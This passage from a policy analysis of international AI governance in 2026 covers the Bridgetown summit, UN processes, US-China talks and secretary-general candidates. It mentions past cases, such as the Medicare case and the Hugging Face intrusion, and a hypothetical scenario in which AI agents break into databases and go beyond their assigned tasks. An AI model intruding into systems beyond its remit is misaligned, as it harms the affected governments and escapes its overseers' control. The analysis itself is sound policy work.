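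Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted more direct protection. Asked whether a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency, she said yes to both. She would make the switch a condition of buying the product. The switch would help if a model that Barbados was using went wrong, but not against an agent that breaks in from elsewhere, as in the Medicare case. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, also has little power to set conditions for a large company. The Caribbean Community would have more bargaining power if it made the demand jointly, but according to Ramlal the Community is the only comparable regional bloc without a collective AI instrument.

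The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

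In such a pool, several countries would share one data centre, and their universities, ministries and start-ups would book time on it. Sharing makes sense because a small country would struggle to pay for its own centre and might leave it idle for much of the year. At an earlier panel on access to computing power, Martin Tisné warned of underused "white elephant" data centres, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. The same summary cites an estimate that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year. If that is right, fewer than 300 GPUs running continuously would supply it, whereas the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands.

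The estimate can only cover fairly modest uses, because nobody could train a frontier model with 300 GPUs. That many GPUs would be enough to run open models, adapt them and test how they behave in local languages. The Panel's November brief discusses the value of such tests, since models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. But a pool would not let anyone inspect closed models, and it would depend on chips designed mostly by American companies, whose sales the US government can block.

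Xinhua's accounts of the summit mention no funding amount or host for a first pool. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could pay for the pool if governments and companies contributed.

### Whether universal bodies are worth the wait

Guterres bases his case for the UN on legitimacy. He said in Bridgetown that it should lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. Countries are also more likely to apply rules they helped to write. Gill added that models come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". A warning system limited to twenty rich countries, for example, would miss an agent practising its methods on a poorly defended network in another country.

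But the UN is slow, and the governments with the most power over AI can ignore it. In a report carried by The Express Tribune, the news agency AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants found the Geneva session abstract and saw no clear path from it, though others called it the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. At another discussion, Bella Wilkinson argued that universal agreement is out of reach for now, but that coalitions could agree on some priorities (Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*).

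A less obvious problem is that a universal body follows the wishes of its majority. Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain, and in the consultations before Geneva they put capacity ahead of safety. The Bridgetown document seems to reflect this, as its clearest demand is for investment. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the summit that in some ways AI was "moving faster than the speed of safety" and that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. A UN process could easily speed up that spread and leave safety to the companies.

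Smaller groups have been faster than the UN. Norway and Finland needed about a week for the Call. The United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement in June, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. But none of these efforts has put a binding limit on a leading developer, and neither has the UN. The American and Chinese groups are also rivals, so a country that wants to work with both powers may find it easiest to do so at the UN.

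Including every country helps more with some tasks than with others. A common form for incident reports becomes more useful with each country that adopts it, and testing in a thousand languages needs people who speak them. For these tasks, a slow process that includes everyone is probably better than a quick one that doesn't. But limits on training the most capable models depend mainly on the United States and China, however many other countries agree.

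### Who will inherit the proposal

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, about eleven months before the deadline he set. He told AFP he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". In early December, no successor had been chosen. To win the Security Council's recommendation, a candidate needs nine votes and no veto. The tenth straw poll, on 30 November, again failed to produce a winner, and diplomats were discussing a caretaker, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

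Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, led that poll with eleven votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana had eight each. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had seven.

Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* compares what four candidates had said about AI earlier in the race. Grynspan treats it mainly as an economic change that could leave poorer countries further behind. She is the only one of the four already using it inside the UN, where her agency lost a fifth of its posts but, by her account, kept up its work. Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, worries about dependence on foreign technology and would use AI to translate UN business into more languages. Michelle Bachelet, a former president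 of Chile, called in 2021 for a moratorium on AI systems that threaten human rights. She was no longer a candidate by mid-October, when Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 6th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) listed the seven who remained.

Grossi called AI "in and by itself neutral" and said more about using it to modernise the organisation than about governing it. This is a little surprising, since he runs the inspectorate that supporters of AI verification most often cite as a model. Jérôme Crettol approves of Grossi's practical emphasis in his article for Envoy, but he runs a company that sells AI tools to diplomats. Nusseibeh entered the race too late to be included in Crettol's comparison, though her government was among the first to sign the Call.

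According to Crettol, none of the four candidates had made a global safety framework a priority. Grynspan's concern for countries left behind fits the part of Guterres's plan on capacity, which she could take up without offending any permanent member. Pressing for independent oversight of American and Chinese models would be riskier for any candidate, because the United States and China can both veto the appointment.

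## What analysts concluded about international cooperation on AI

In the Center on International Cooperation's review of the high-level week, Joris de Mooij describes governments working on AI at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, such as the signatories of the Call; the narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents; and the UN's universal processes. He suggests these efforts "might eventually meet" in the UN processes.

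This description is fairly accurate, but the three did not make equal progress. The coalition and the two powers each published something they had agreed on. The universal processes gained only a brief from the Scientific Panel and some requests from Guterres.

The scheme also has no place for the Security Council, which is neither a coalition of like-minded states nor universal, or for the companies that signed the Paris Declaration or planned their own standards body. It also leaves out legislators in California and the EU, who are the main source of the legal duties that frontier developers already have, rather than diplomacy at any scale.

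De Mooij's suggestion that the efforts might converge at the UN is easier to test. Eight days before the review, he had named the main obstacle in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026): including everyone makes the Global Dialogue legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The co-chairs of the next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027, are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priorities. If they take up the Call's incident reporting, or an American-Chinese definition of an incident, de Mooij will look right. If the two days are spent on prepared speeches and the Assembly doesn't renew the Dialogue, the efforts will have lost the most obvious place to converge.

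### How much depends on Washington and Beijing

Tanner and colleagues report that experts brought together by the Brookings Institution on 23 July doubted the General Assembly would achieve anything substantive unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. The experts' examples were incidents involving openly released models and the reporting of AI risks in the financial sector.

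The United States and China had just held rival summits. In June, ten new partners joined the US-led Pax Silica, bringing it to 24 signatories, and in July China gathered the founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organisation. The experts were not very impressed by either. Speakers noted that the Chinese body had no Western participants and few African ones, and said it was more for show than a source of clear commitments. Several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. Many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, because the US government had delayed the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5.

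The forecast about the Assembly was right, though fairly safe. The only agreement involving both powers covered a specific issue, as the experts had said it would have to, and the two governments negotiated it outside the UN. The agreement also shows that the divide in the briefing's title was not complete. An Assembly decision that, without help from Washington or Beijing, changed what a frontier developer does would be stronger evidence against the experts. The Paris Declaration comes closest, but it came from a coalition rather than the Assembly.

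The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), published on the last day of the general debate, describes the American government as seeing no need for global controls and the Chinese government as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Kratsios's speech to the Security Council clearly supports this description of the American position. According to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, he also offered allies and partners a share of the technology's benefits.

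But the American government does want early access to frontier models. In June President Trump signed an order under which developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days' access before a release, as Tanner and colleagues describe. The scheme is voluntary and rules out licensing. Even so, it suggests that Washington's objection is at least partly about who examines the models.

The Chinese half is weaker, since supporting a UN role does not commit China to inspections. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its developers' training processes or to their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If so, China would support UN oversight only up to about the point where it became effective. A Chinese offer to let outsiders run tests on a developer's own computers would be evidence against this view.

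In March, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) made the broader argument that binding coordination on many aspects of AI was "close to impossible". The American government can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little by accepting limits from abroad. Companies rather than states increasingly control the computing power and the frontier models. Countries such as Britain are counting on AI for growth and have put innovation ahead of regulation.

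The summer's incidents had led to nothing binding by early December, which is consistent with Chatham House's argument. Its claim that Washington preferred to shield its AI industry from any regulation has held up less well, because by September the heads of several leading laboratories were asking for limits. A government can still shield companies that don't want it, but it loses its best justification for doing so. If Congress passed something like Anthropic's draft law, an international version would look less far-fetched.

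Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that middle powers, countries with some influence but well behind the United States and China, increasingly see a need to cooperate. The growth of the Call since September supports this. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) adds that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs American and Chinese support. That support will be hard to get, because Britain's foreign secretary wants a single set of global standards and the American government doesn't.

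### A missed chance or a beginning

Analysts disagreed most sharply about the summit between Trump and Xi. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, warned that the summit may be remembered as a "fatal blunder". It blamed both governments and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action. A day earlier, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had presented the summit as the start of a dialogue.

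The two assessments differ partly because Prescott compares the summit with what the leaders could have done, while the newsletter's headline compares it with having no dialogue at all. It might be fairer to judge the summit against goals written beforehand. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had called for a way to define urgent safety concerns and for sharing AI research. The two governments' summit texts contain neither.

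Prescott has the stronger argument for now, but "fatal" is accurate only if the chance does not come back, and the two leaders have met since. A working channel with a shared definition would be evidence against his view. The more hopeful reading would be wrong if the promised second round never took place, just as none followed the Geneva talks of 2024.

Prescott is right to include the industry. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, which required no treaty. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the executives who backed Amodei's call to slow down had not helped with the details.

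Aguirre (2026) made a similar complaint about the UN speeches in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Aguirre is a campaigner, so his response was predictable, but the news agency Reuters, which has no such stake, also gave a modest summary. Slodkowski (2026), in *Six big takeaways from a turbulent week of UN diplomacy*, wrote that global powers had used the venue to debate AI risks with industry leaders, which falls well short of agreement.

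### Whether the tracks help or hinder one another

De Mooij hopes the three tracks will join up, but there is an older argument that they need not. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected AI governance to consist of many institutions, each doing the tasks that suited it. Some would include all countries and others only like-minded ones. The Bennett School (2026), at the University of Cambridge, goes further and prefers this arrangement to a grand bargain. It argues that negotiated frameworks can collapse when relations worsen or governments change, whereas priorities that institutions reach independently are harder to undo.

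Incident reporting is the best example. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that California, New York and China all have rules for reporting serious AI incidents. The Call's signatories, the American and Chinese negotiators and Guterres all took up the subject in the autumn.

But the analysts didn't reach this agreement independently. They were all reacting to the same summer's events, and often to the same few people, such as Amodei and Bengio. Their agreement could fade as memory of the Hugging Face intrusion does. They also agree on little more than the subject, since none of them has published a definition of an incident that the others use.

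Many governments evidently see no need to choose just one track. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Call in September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's foreign minister signed the Call a day before President Erdoğan asked the Assembly for a UN convention on AI. Governments may be doing this out of conviction or to avoid backing the wrong group.

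Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers join a Washington-led framework by default when they haven't built their own. Its evidence is Pax Silica, which Japan and South Korea joined early and the EU joined in June, after France initially opposed it. The Call's growth is some evidence against this, although its signatories have built very little so far.

Poorer countries worry that pacing frontier AI could shut them out. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Pakistan, which supported pacing, as warning that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If twenty or thirty mostly richer governments set the capability thresholds, other countries may refuse to apply them at the UN, even if the thresholds are sensible.

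The most practical form of competition is over definitions. Participants in the Brookings discussion warned that incident reports can't be compared if jurisdictions use different methods. New York and California have coordinated their definitions for this reason, but nobody has taken on coordinating definitions across the Call, the incident channel and the UN. One participant thought the UN should coordinate existing bodies without creating new frameworks. Guterres has since asked for a new framework, but writing a common definition would fit either approach.

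The US-China and UN tracks can help each other on incident reporting, because each additional government that reports makes the record more useful. They are more likely to hinder each other on binding rules. Washington can cite its channel with Beijing as proof that nothing wider is necessary, and Beijing can praise the UN without being bound by it.

### An American company's agent in an Australian database

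Suppose that an American company's agent again gets into an Australian government database, as one did in June 2026, and that everything agreed by early December applies.

Australia signed the Call, so it could send a report to the other signatories the same day, but it would have to decide for itself what to include and whom to send it to. Tanner and colleagues mention existing terminology from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. An intrusion that did no damage might be only a hazard, so the signatories would need to share reports of both. The Call gives Australia no claim on the developer, because no company signed it.

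The incident channel connects Washington and Beijing but doesn't include Australia. The two governments might use it if the same agent had also reached Chinese systems. Australia can already contact Washington through the two countries' cybersecurity agencies, which work closely together, but American officials may know nothing about the incident. Trump's June order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, but coordination through it is voluntary for companies.

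Any UN member can bring a situation that might endanger peace to the Security Council, even without a seat there. Doing so over a portal of health statistics would be an odd way for Australia to treat an ally. The case would be stronger if the agent had shut down hospitals, but the United States could still veto any decision. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes a Council that has debated AI repeatedly and is increasingly aware of its risks. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* suggests that interested members could monitor AI's effects on security "without wading into the politics of jurisdiction". The Council's new informal expert group could do this by asking Australia for a briefing.

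The Scientific Panel could do the most with the case afterwards, by comparing the intrusion with others and publishing a brief within weeks. It would also have better evidence than it had on Hugging Face if Australia published its correspondence with the company, as it did in November. But the Panel still couldn't demand the agent's logs.

International law doesn't fill the gap. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights, but governments dispute how far this applies to computer networks. Because this duty depends on what the state knows, the less a developer tells Washington, the weaker Australia's complaint against Washington becomes.

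American state laws help a little more. GCSP notes that California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" and that New York sets a limit of about 72 hours. But most of the categories in California's law, as passed in 2025, involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion into a statistics portal would probably not qualify. The reports also go to state officials, who have no duty to pass them to Canberra.

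| Task | Who can do it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an agent has gone beyond its task | The developer, if it monitors internal runs | An outside check that it does |
| Tell the Australian government | The developer | A duty, a deadline and a named recipient |
| Warn other countries | Australia, through the Call | A common form and a list of contacts |
| Check the developer's account | Evaluators whom the developer admits | A right for the affected country to see the agent's records |
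| Decide who pays for damage | Australian courts, if they can reach the company | An agreed rule on liability across borders |
| Draw lessons | The Scientific Panel | The power to obtain evidence |

The most damaging gap is that none of the Call, the channel, the Council or the Panel makes anyone responsible for telling the affected government, and most of the other tasks have to wait until that government has been told. This gap is also among the easiest to close. Australia could use the law it plans for 2027 to make prompt notice a condition of selling AI to Australian customers, and OpenAI's apology suggests that a company with business there would comply. A developer with no Australian customers could ignore such a law, but if the EU and all 32 states that have signed the Call adopted the same clause, few frontier developers could realistically ignore it.
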